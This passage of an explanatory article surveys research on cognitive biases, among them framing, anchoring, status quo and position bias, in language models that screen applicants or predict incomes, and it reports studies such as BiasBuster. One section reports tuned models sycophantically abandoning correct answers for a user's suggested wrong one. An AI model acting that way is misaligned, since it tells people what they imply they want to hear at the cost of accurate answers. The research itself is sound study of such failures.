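# Cognitive biases in large language models that judge applicants and predict incomes

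## What it means to say that a language model has a cognitive bias

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Employers and researchers use such models to judge people or help judge them, for example to decide whom to interview, whom to admit to a course, or whether someone with a given age, job and education earns a high income. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of such judgments from a stated norm, such as the norm that the same case should get the same answer. The idea comes from psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people estimating something uncertain rely on mental shortcuts that are mostly useful but produce predictable errors. For a language model, the term describes only the pattern in its answers, whatever the cause.

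### From a profile to a decision

To have a language model judge an applicant, a user writes a prompt, the text given to the model, containing the applicant's details, instructions and a question. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It has no built-in output for "hire" or "reject", so the user has to turn those probabilities into a decision.

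Suppose the question is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with A for yes and B for no. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) sets out the usual calculation, which uses only the probabilities of the two letters:

r = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If A has a probability of 0.42 and B has 0.28, with the rest on other tokens, the risk score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, that counts as a yes. Because models tend to favour options in certain positions, the researchers ran each question with the options in every order and averaged the scores. They also tried a prompt that asks for a number, which is a different measurement and may give a different result.

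Most chatbot users take the generated text, such as "Option 1", as the model's answer. This works for an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training in following instructions, but it works badly for a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found that base models often produced more questions rather than an answer, so they instead compared the likelihood of each permitted answer. They also corrected for any general tendency to favour a label such as "Option 2", which would otherwise look like a preference for the option with that label.

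The format of the decision also varies. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), five models judged each profile with a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a ranking among four candidates. A finding of bias therefore describes how a model responds to a particular way of asking.

### Four norms

To call an answer biased, one has to state the right answer, or at least which two answers should have matched. Most research on decisions about people uses one or more of four norms to do this.

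A model should give the same answer to the same case however the prompt presents it. For example, its shortlist should be the same whether a reference says that a salesperson met her target in nine months out of ten or that she missed it in one month out of ten.

A model's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 70% of the applicants given a 0.7 probability of staying at least a year should stay. Calibration matters most for predictions of income.

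Adding an irrelevant alternative should not change a model's choice between candidates. If a model picks Anna over Ben, it should not switch to Ben when Carl, who is worse than Ben on every count, also applies. Itzhak and colleagues point out that no fixed ranking of the candidates could produce such a switch.

Equal applicants should fare equally. Two identical CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, should have the same chance.

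Tests of cognitive bias other than calibration don't require known outcomes, so they can be used in hiring, where there is seldom a correct answer. *CogBias* (2026) restricts the term to departures from a computable truth, such as the result of a probability calculation, which would exclude many tests of hiring. A wider definition that includes the effects of irrelevant details fits the subject better. Researchers can test for these effects by writing two versions of a case that differ only in one such detail and comparing the answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant earlier number, by asking what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether the share should exceed 74%.

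Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns such a comparison into a score:

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the irrelevant element, and n is the number of points on the answer scale. The sign k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction psychologists find in people. For example, if an anchor that raises people's answers moves the model's average from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2. A score of −0.2 is an equally large departure from the norm, but in the opposite direction to people's.

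The norms are open to dispute. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, object that a doctor may choose the wording with the alternatives in mind, so the wording carries information. The same could be true of a referee who dwells on the one bad month. It isn't true in an experiment where the researcher wrote both versions from the same facts, though the model can't distinguish the two situations. The paper's title is right in any case, because a model that rejects every applicant is perfectly consistent but doesn't make good decisions.

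### Social bias, chance and plain error

A social bias is a systematic difference in how people are judged because of the group they belong to or seem to belong to. Dentella and colleagues give the example of a model that describes a man when asked for a philosopher, because male names appear closer to that word in its training text. The survival-rate example is not a social bias, because it does not involve judging people by their group.

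Cognitive and social biases can overlap, as an old puzzle about a man called Steve shows. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) described Steve as shy, withdrawn and helpful and asked three chatbots, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, how likely he was to work in each of five occupations. All three chose librarian. The cognitive error is to judge by how much Steve resembles a librarian and ignore how many people do each job. The resemblance itself rests on a stereotype about librarians. Talboy and Fuller treated equal odds for all five jobs as the right answer, which is doubtful because occupations differ greatly in size. A screening model that marks down a quiet applicant for a sales job is also judging by resemblance. If it infers the quietness from the applicant's nationality, the result is a social bias as well.

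The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and some of this variation can remain even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always output its most probable token. Comparing a single run under each of two names therefore can't separate bias from chance. To capture this variation, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) sent each of 210 résumés 20 times to each of four open-weight models, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. A model that shortlists a résumé in 12 of 20 runs under each name is inconsistent but not biased between the names, whereas counts of 18 and 8 would be hard to explain by chance.

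A language model can give a wrong answer without showing a cognitive bias. Talboy and Fuller asked whether the percentage of African countries that belong to the United Nations is higher or lower than 95, expecting the number to act as an anchor. The true figure is 100%, but Bard answered 54%, apparently because Africa has 54 member countries. Nothing suggests that the 95 caused this mistake.

Skill also affects the score, because a model can score near zero either through sound judgment or by giving answers that have little to do with the question. Someone who cannot follow an argument at all cannot be misled by its conclusion, and something similar holds for models. Itzhak and colleagues found that accuracy and bias on the same logic problems rose together across three successive GPT-3 models. The oldest, DaVinci, nearly always chose the last option when it had to pick a product, whatever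 the products were.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

Researchers often call a model's biases human-like. This can mean that the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, by the same amount, or for the same reason. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Even the direction of a model's bias is less reliable than early work suggested. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that between 18 and 57 percent of answers were consistent with a human bias, according to Kraishan. Kraishan's own tests, published in October 2026, covered six biases in seven models from the Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Anchoring ran in the human direction in all seven models, with an average score of +0.16. Framing, the effect of switching between equivalent wordings, ran in the opposite direction in all seven, with an average of −0.34. Loss aversion,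 escalation of commitment and confirmation bias were also reversed in every model, though with only five test items per bias these reversals are not statistically secure. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which compares models with a human sample on 16 bias experiments, also reports no framing effect in its DeepSeek models and a reversed sunk-cost effect in all models but one.

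*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of the size of a bias in people and in models. In the study, 1,648 people each made one of six classic choices in conversation with a chatbot. Models then received each person's demographic details and the transcript up to the choice, and were asked to answer as that person. In one problem an assistant professor chooses between two colleges, and in some versions already works at one of them. People tended to choose the college where the professor already worked. The study measured this effect with Cohen's h, a distance between two percentages that runs from 0 to about 3.14. It was 0.46 for people after a simple conversation and 2.78 for GPT-4.1 under a neutral instruction. An h of 0.46 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 72%, for example,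 and an h of 2.78 to a rise from 3% to 100%. Part of the gap may arise because the models ran at temperature 0, where a model that leans 60 to 40 towards an answer gives it every time, while people with the same lean vary in their answers.

GPT-4.1 matched the presence or absence of a human bias in 9 of 12 comparisons and the newer GPT-5 in only 4, so later models are not always closer to people. The size of a given bias also varies. In the digital-twin experiments, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the models' answers refused a vaccine, against roughly 45% among people, so the models showed far less omission bias, the preference for harm through inaction. But *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two other models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

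A shared cause is the hardest to establish because matching answers are not enough. One approach is to change the conditions and check whether people and the model respond in the same way. Pilli and Nallur had half their participants first complete a conversation full of arithmetic and things to remember. This increased a framing effect in a choice between public transport and a car from 0.23 to 0.57, as psychologists would expect of people whose attention is already strained. In GPT-4.1, the same effect shrank slightly, from 2.22 to 1.98. When the model was explicitly told to be susceptible to bias, the conversation increased the effect, as it had in people, but the model also showed a huge bias in an investment problem where people showed none.

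Kraishan tested whether more reasoning weakens these errors in models, as it should if fast, associative thinking causes them in people and a model's written-out reasoning corresponds to slow deliberation. More reasoning did not reliably weaken them in any model, but the test covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens when allowed 8,192. Models can also differ from people in their pattern of mistakes. In a memory task in *CogBattery* (2026), both raised false alarms at items that resembled the target, but models raised many more than people did at items that did not resemble it.

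### Do models inherit the biases from human text?

Many authors expect human biases in language models for a reason that sounds almost too obvious to test. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Human writing carries traces of human errors of judgment.
2. Training on that writing makes a model reproduce its frequent patterns.
3. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant leaves those patterns in place.
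4. So the assistant's judgments show the human errors.

The opening premise has decent support. Dentella and colleagues cite evidence that word statistics reflect how people imagine maps and perceive numbers. But the same text includes psychology books that explain the errors and give the correct answers. Pilli and Nallur warn that their choice problems are widespread in existing datasets, so a model may be reproducing the known result of a famous experiment. In that case, the model would have learned the result from the literature about bias, and might not show the same bias when it judges CVs.

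If the rest of the argument held, base models should already show the biases. In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions on three of them. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain, such as $3,000, over a gamble that is worth more on average, such as an 80% chance of $4,000. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. The attraction effect is the one in the Anna, Ben and Carl case, but here the options are products, and the decoy could make either the cheaper or the more expensive one look better.

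| Model | Training | Certainty | Belief (valid arguments) | Attraction, cheaper | Attraction, dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | base | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| DaVinci-002 | tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| DaVinci-003 | tuned, with human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | base | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
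| Mistral | base | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

The tuned models scored higher on the certainty effect and belief bias in every comparison, although the increase from T5 to Flan-T5 on the certainty effect was not statistically significant. The results for the attraction effect are less clear, because Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, which left almost no room for an increase.

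These numbers seem to count against the idea that tuned models inherit the bias from their base models, but the base models may have scored low because they could not handle the question. The researchers checked this by placing a few examples of the format before the question. Most base scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of its tuned version. So in at least one case, the bias was there before tuning and the test format had hidden it.

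In a 2025 follow-up, Itzhak and colleagues trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data, which is evidence against the instruction data being the source of the biases. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

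The paper concludes that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The experiment shows that the base model matters more than the choice between two instruction datasets, but 0.104 is a loose fit, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text. A bigger problem for the inheritance argument is that the two models' biases ran in opposite directions. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias for valid arguments, while T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. Since both models learned from human writing, human writing alone cannot have set the direction of their biases.

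Evidence that tuning brings out biases has grown. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C, and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. In three other model families, the base model switched 1% to 4% as often as the tuned one. Qwen-2.5-7B was the exception and switched more often before tuning than after. This may be because its developers used tuned models to filter and generate part of its pretraining data, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

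The 2025 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Gupta and colleagues asked at which stage of training a susceptibility becomes visible, and found that for misleading cues it is mostly tuning. Itzhak and colleagues asked why tuned models differ in their biases, and found that the base model matters more than tuning. Both results could hold if tuning brings out tendencies that differ between base models. But all these experiments used models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and nobody has shown that base models and tuning play the same roles in the largest ones.

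Some biases cannot be copies of human error. The models in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing, and people did not show this tendency. According to Dolan, the base version of Llama 3.1 had neither this yes–no bias nor the omission bias, while the version tuned as a chatbot had both. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) identifies another cause in the design of the network. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, so the order of items can affect a model's answer whatever the training text contained. A model's preference for the first candidate on a list may therefore not come from human bias.

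The inheritance argument is therefore a fair reason to look for human biases in a model, but it does not show that the model has them. An employer cannot assume that its screening software makes the same errors as people, or that last year's test of the same product still holds. When Talboy and Fuller asked Bard to choose between two disease programmes in March 2023, its answer changed with the wording. In August the product was still called Bard, but its answer to the same prompts no longer changed with the wording.

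## Anchoring, framing and default options in judging applicants

Researchers have tested whether models that judge applicants make several well-known human errors. Anchoring, the framing effect and status quo bias are among the easiest to test for, because the test needs only a small change to the prompt, which an employer can also make by accident.

Anchoring is the influence of an irrelevant earlier number on a later estimate. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) recounts the classic experiment, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. When a model judges applicants, the anchor can be an earlier score or the model's own decision about the previous applicant.

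The framing effect is a change of answer between equivalent wordings of a question. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by asking people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People tended to choose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but to gamble when it was described as 400 people dying. In admissions, the same decision can be worded as "Will you admit this student?" or "Will you reject this student?"

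Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs or the default option over a change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 with choices about budgets, investments and college jobs. Their 486 student participants showed a pronounced bias, according to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025). In the applicant version, a professor chooses among several students and has already worked with one of them.

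### How BiasBuster scores each bias

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, wrote such prompts for student admissions and called the result BiasBuster. Of its 13,465 prompts, 5,449 test anchoring, 3,000 test framing, and 2,016 test status quo bias along with a general preference for early options. The remaining 3,000 ask whether a student is good at maths and vary only the student's gender. The students are fictitious and the scenario is new, which guards against memorised answers. The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. All four models are several generations old, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

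The framing score is the difference between the shares of students a model admits under the two questions. The gender test compares the share of women the model labels good at maths with the share of men it labels that way.

In the status quo test, the model chooses one of four students for a lab. The four come from a pool of 16 and rotate through the positions, so an unbiased model should choose each position a quarter of the time. One version of the prompt adds that the professor worked with student A during a summer internship, without indicating how it went. Student A comes first on the list, so a share above a quarter could be due to position alone. Comparing the results with those from a neutral version that leaves out the internship helps separate the two effects. The neutral version also shows whether the model prefers the first two options to the last two.

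Anchoring is harder to score. The model judges students one after another in a single conversation, with its earlier decisions still in view, and then judges the same students in other orders. Let r be the model's overall admission rate and r_i the share of orders in which it admits student i. The score for each student is a distance between two pairs of probabilities, which simplifies:

d_i = √[(r_i − r)² + ((1 − r_i) − (1 − r))²] / √2 = |r_i − r|

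The final score d is the average over all students. Echterhoff and colleagues read a high d as confidence, because the model then reaches the same decision about a student whatever the order. If a model admits the same 30% of students in every order, d is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If it admits 30% at random, every student's admission rate is close to 0.3 and d is close to 0.

GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.362, GPT-4 0.250, Llama 2 13B 0.200 and Llama 2 7B 0.079. These scores are hard to interpret. The highest possible score is 2r(1 − r), where r is the admission rate, so a perfectly consistent model that admits only 2% of students scores about 0.04 and looks erratic. The results table gives no admission rates for this task. A low score also has several possible causes, including random variation between runs, and the score does not show whether several rejections in a row make another rejection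 more or less likely. BiasBuster therefore offers only weak evidence of anchoring, though its evidence on framing is much clearer.

### One verb, twice as many admissions

GPT-4 admitted 75 of 200 students (37.5%) when asked whether to admit them and 156 (78%) when asked whether to reject them. The rest of the prompt was the same, including the information that about 30 in 100 applicants get in and the instruction to answer "admit" or "reject". Changing the verb changed the decision for at least 81 students, and possibly more, since some may have switched in the opposite direction.

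GPT-3.5-turbo's answers also changed, but in the opposite direction. It admitted 68.5% of applicants when asked whether to admit them and 52% when asked whether to reject them. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to go along with what the question proposed, whereas GPT-4 tended to turn it down, much like the later models that leaned towards "no" in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments. Both patterns are quite different from the disease problem, in which people choose between a sure thing and a gamble. The admissions result is a framing effect in the broad sense, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 is averse to losses as people are.

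A small framing gap can be misleading. Llama 2 7B had the smallest gap of the four models, 0.2 percentage points, because it admitted almost no students under either question (0.2% under one and none under the other).

People favour the default option, but every model except GPT-4 chose student A less often when the prompt mentioned the internship that made A the default. GPT-4 showed no clear status quo bias either. All four models preferred the first two options to the last two, an example of position bias.

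Llama 2 7B called 57.8% of the men and 25.7% of the women good at maths, although their records were identical. GPT-4 favoured women by two percentage points. Such gaps may depend on how the question is worded, since *DeFrame* (2026) reports that positive and negative versions of a question produce substantially different levels of measured social bias.

### What four prompt remedies did

Echterhoff and colleagues tried four ways to remove the biases by changing the prompt:

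- A general warning told the model to be mindful of cognitive bias, without naming one.
- A single example showed the bias or the correct behaviour. For framing, it presented one student under both questions and stated that the outcome should be the same.
- Paired examples showed both wrong and right behaviour.
- In the method called selfhelp, the model first rewrote the prompt so that a reviewer would not be biased, and then answered the new version.

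The table gives the percentage of students admitted when the question was whether to admit, followed by the percentage when it was whether to reject.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 / 52.0 | 37.5 / 78.0 | 0.2 / 6.2 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| General warning | 55.5 / 52.0 | 36.0 / 83.0 | 15.3 / 14.3 | 2.0 / 7.8 |
| One example | 44.5 / 35.0 | 42.5 / 83.5 | 43.2 / 100.0 | 99.6 / 100.0 |
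| Paired examples | 41.0 / 38.0 | 37.0 / 94.0 | 72.9 / 99.9 | 54.2 / 0.0 |
| Model rewrites prompt | 43.5 / 51.5 | 27.0 / 28.0 | 35.5 / 31.1 | 46.2 / 39.5 |

The warning helped GPT-3.5-turbo but slightly widened GPT-4's gap, and paired examples widened it further, to 57 points. With one example, Llama 2 7B admitted practically everyone, so its gap of 0.4 points doesn't show that the example removed the bias. One example also made the answers to the maths question nearly uniform. Llama 2 7B called every student good at maths, while GPT-3.5-turbo went from saying so of more than half the students to at most one in 200. Echterhoff and colleagues mark such cases as failures to follow the instructions.

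Rewriting the prompt nearly eliminated GPT-4's gap and brought its admission rate close to the stated 30%. The gap shrank because both versions then ended with a neutral question and hardly differed. In a published example, GPT-4 replaced "Will you admit this student?" with "What is your decision for this applicant?", and it left the biasing words in only 2.7% of the framing prompts. An admissions office could get much of the same benefit by writing the neutral question itself.

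Letting a model edit an application also risks removing too much information. In one published rewrite, GPT-4 removed the student's gender, as intended, but also her country of origin. In another, it deleted the internship with student A, which a professor might well want to know about.

Rewriting could not work for anchoring, because the supposed bias comes from the model's own earlier decisions. The researchers showed each model the full list of students and decisions and let it change them. GPT-3.5-turbo changed 5.2% of its decisions and GPT-4 changed 17.5%, but Llama 2 7B changed 39.9% and Llama 2 13B changed 52.1%, which suggests that the Llama models' first decisions were unreliable.

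### Do the results hold beyond admissions?

BiasBuster covers one scenario and four models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, with five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 in all. Each test compares a pair of answers, a₁ and a₂, and the score in its most common form is:

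m = k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

As in Kraishan's score, k is +1 or −1, and a positive result generally means a shift in the human direction. But a move from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale scores 2/7, or about 0.29, here and 0.2 in Kraishan's study, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

The average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring. Anchoring scores ranged from −0.05 in WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 in Claude 3 Haiku. Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability. Status quo bias was one of only two biases with a strongly negative average, meaning that the models tended to choose change. This supports BiasBuster's odd internship result.

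Other experiments on defaults found the opposite. Pilli and Nallur found that GPT-4.1 stuck to the status quo far more than people did, and in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) GPT models reproduced the human preference for the status quo when told to act like humans. In both cases the model was imitating a person. BiasBuster asked the model to decide which student to admit, which is closer to what a recruiter wants, so its result is probably the better guide to screening.

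*The Bias is in the Details* tests 45 models for eight biases, using more than 2.8 million responses. The average share of bias-consistent answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The range was wider for framing, from 5.9% for o4-mini to 86.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and narrower for anchoring, from 19.2% to 50.7%. Most of the reduction in bias from increasing model size came below 32 billion parameters.

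These percentages measure something different from BiasBuster's gaps. An answer counts as biased if it matches the option the bias would favour, even if the model would have chosen it anyway. In one framing example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Picking the second is wrong, since the first has an 89% success rate, but a model could make that mistake through poor arithmetic rather than because of the framing.

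In another example, a highly qualified candidate seems irritable and disengaged at interview, and the biased answer is to conclude that the candidate is a poor fit without asking whether something is wrong. Adding detail to the prompt reduced most biases but increased this one, perhaps because it drew attention to the misleading behaviour.

### Framing in newer models

Framing effects in newer models seem to depend largely on whether the model reasons before it answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on risky choices and found that gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference. *The Bias is in the Details* found a similar difference between two models of the same size. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave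 biased answers to 18.2% of framing questions, compared with 39.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. Their rates on anchoring questions were much closer, at 22.4% and 27.7%.

The effect can still be very large when models answer without reasoning. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models this way on four scenarios modelled on the disease problem (*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, 2026). All six chose the safe option much less often when the options were worded as losses. The difference was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62 for GPT-4.1 and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

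A real application contains much more information than a three-line puzzle, so it matters whether extra information reduces the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand let the models open up to four cards with details such as cost, timing and side effects. GPT-4.1's framing gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 11 with two and 4 with four. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards, but rose to 66 with four. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact, because most cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble and a model that always chooses the safe option has no framing gap.

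A model's probabilities can also shift without changing its decisions. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which chose the risky option in only 15 of 500 answers to the loss wording of the original problem. In an edited version, Jev chose the safe option in all 1,000 answers, but the loss wording lowered its stated probability for the risky option by about 11 points. In people, the loss wording has the opposite effect. An employer who ranks applicants by probability or moves the cut-off would be exposed to shifts that the yes-or-no answers do not reveal.

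The wording of a prompt may change who gets a clear answer from a model. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the recommendation category in 32.4% of 6,644 sets of high-stakes prompts. About 98% of those changes involved the answer "uncertain", so direct reversals between yes and no were rare. But if a firm sends uncertain cases to a human recruiter, the wording could determine which applicants the recruiter sees.

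In the study closest to everyday hiring, *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave open models several versions of the same candidate's résumé. The versions contained identical evidence of competence but differed in wording, structure and polish, and the models' screening decisions changed with these differences. A model's ability to pick out stronger candidates did not reliably predict how consistent its decisions were across versions, so an employer has to test the two separately.

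### When the anchor is an earlier score

Some newer models, including all seven that Kraishan tested, still show anchoring but not human-like framing effects. For hiring, the question is which numbers in a screening process act as anchors.

To measure anchoring, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability a model assigned to each answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average, instead of relying on a single generated answer. The study compared these averages after anchors of 10 and 65. Its questions resembled the one about African countries, which it excluded from the overall results because that question may have been in the models' training data. The high anchor usually raised the estimates, with a median shift of 7.17 points. The human shift was 20 points, but it came from a single question and is not directly comparable. All six models were small, the largest being Llama 2 7B, so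 the study provides little evidence about the systems an employer would buy today.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied a situation much closer to screening software. Eight models graded 20 texts of decent quality on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the text and the grading rules. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was a random number below 4, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

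The added lines lowered the average grade in seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the falls were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's results barely changed, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The earlier score came with an attempt number, so the experiment cannot isolate the score's effect. But merely calling the text a revision generally had a smaller effect than the full set of lines.

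This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. An anchor should pull a judgment towards itself, so an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new grade more than a 3.9 does. But on a creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's grade fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 after either score, as if only the fact of failing mattered. On a summarising task the size of the score did matter, and each extra point in the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27. These results show only that an earlier failing score can lower the next one, in a way that varies with the task.

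Anchoring is a problem wherever one screening step passes its result to the next. A firm might, for example, use a second model to re-read rejected applications and catch mistakes. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested something similar with real messages that a compliance system had sorted into three categories. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that the system had misclassified. It corrected 48 of them when it did not see the earlier label and 25 when it did. It repeated the earlier mistake in 66% of cases without the label and 82% with it. The two systems agreed more often because the second copied more of the first one's errors, and this agreement could be mistaken for confirmation. If the effect is similar for applicants, a second reader who sees the first verdict would catch about half as many wrongful rejections as one who does not.

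The earlier result can also be a written judgement. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had models summarise résumés in three factual sentences and one sentence evaluating how well the applicant suited the job. Other models then rated the applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The researchers ran each résumé under eight names and counted how often the ratings differed by two points or more. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this happened for 5.4% of résumés when it read the résumé itself, 14.0% when it read only the evaluative sentence and 5.9% when it read the full summary, so the facts mostly corrected the problem. But in the tenth of cases where the evaluative sentences differed most from name to name, 15.2% of full summaries still produced such a gap, about twice the rate for the original résumés.

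### Can the cue be useful information?

Dentella and colleagues' objection that wording can carry information also applies to these cues. A colleague who asks "Will you reject this student?" probably has doubts about the student, and a previous examiner's low mark is evidence that the work is weak.

The argument that models treat a question's wording as a hint doesn't explain BiasBuster's framing result. If it were right, a model should admit fewer students when asked about rejection than when asked about admission. GPT-3.5-turbo did, but GPT-4 admitted more than twice as many.

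The objection is stronger for the default option. Having worked with a student is a real difference between candidates, even if the prompt doesn't say how it went. A professor could reasonably prefer someone familiar, or could infer from the lack of praise that the internship was unremarkable. Because there is no agreed right answer, the models' tendency to avoid student A differs from what people do but may not be an error.

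The influence of earlier scores is the hardest to classify as a bias. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that human raters sometimes benefit from seeing previous scores, and their models had no reason to suspect that the scores were random. Lowering a grade in response to an apparently genuine failure is sensible. Their test on real messages used only wrong labels, although the first system was right about half the time. Because the test did not measure how much correct labels would have helped, the net effect of showing labels is unknown.

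Even a reliable score can do harm if a second model receives it before scoring the applicant itself. Suppose two models are equally accurate and make independent errors. Averaging their scores halves the variance of the error (its average squared size). But if the second model receives the first score and its own score moves halfway towards it, the average gives the first model three quarters of the weight. The variance is then 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 of a single model's, instead of 0.5, so a quarter of the benefit of averaging is lost. A firm can avoid this loss by giving the second model only the application and combining the two scores afterwards.

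## The order of candidates and the presence of weaker ones

When a model reads several applications in one prompt and picks the best, its verdict on one applicant can depend on the order of the applications and on who the other applicants are. Position bias is a preference for a candidate because of their place in the list. The attraction effect, as in the case of Anna, Ben and Carl, raises a candidate's chances when a clearly worse one is also in the list. An employer can cancel position bias by repeating the question with the candidates in other orders, but this doesn't remove the attraction effect.

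### Measuring position bias

The usual test shows a model the same two applications twice, the second time in reverse order. A model without position bias picks the same person both times. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "position consistency" for how stable a judgement is under this swap.

If the researcher knows which application is stronger, the swap gives two numbers. Let s₁ be the share of runs in which the model picks the stronger applicant when that applicant comes first, and s₂ the share when the same applicant comes second:

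overall success = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

position effect = s₂ − s₁

Suppose the model picks the stronger applicant 40% of the time when that applicant is listed first (s₁ = 0.4) and 90% of the time when listed second (s₂ = 0.9). Averaged over both orders, it picks the stronger applicant 65% of the time, but being listed second raises that applicant's chances by 50 percentage points. If the labels stay in place when the applicants are swapped, this difference also includes any preference the model has for a label. The combined effect is all that an employer who always uses the same layout needs to measure.

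### An audit with résumés of known quality

*Can AI Judge You?*, published in November 2026, applied this test to résumés with controlled differences. For each of 14 jobs in India, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé containing only the required qualifications. The researchers then removed the evidence for one, two or three required qualifications, such as database experience for a software engineer, or added one, two or three preferred ones. This gave seven weaker and seven stronger versions per job, and 210 résumés in all. Human experts agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgements, so the label "stronger" is mostly but not perfectly reliable.

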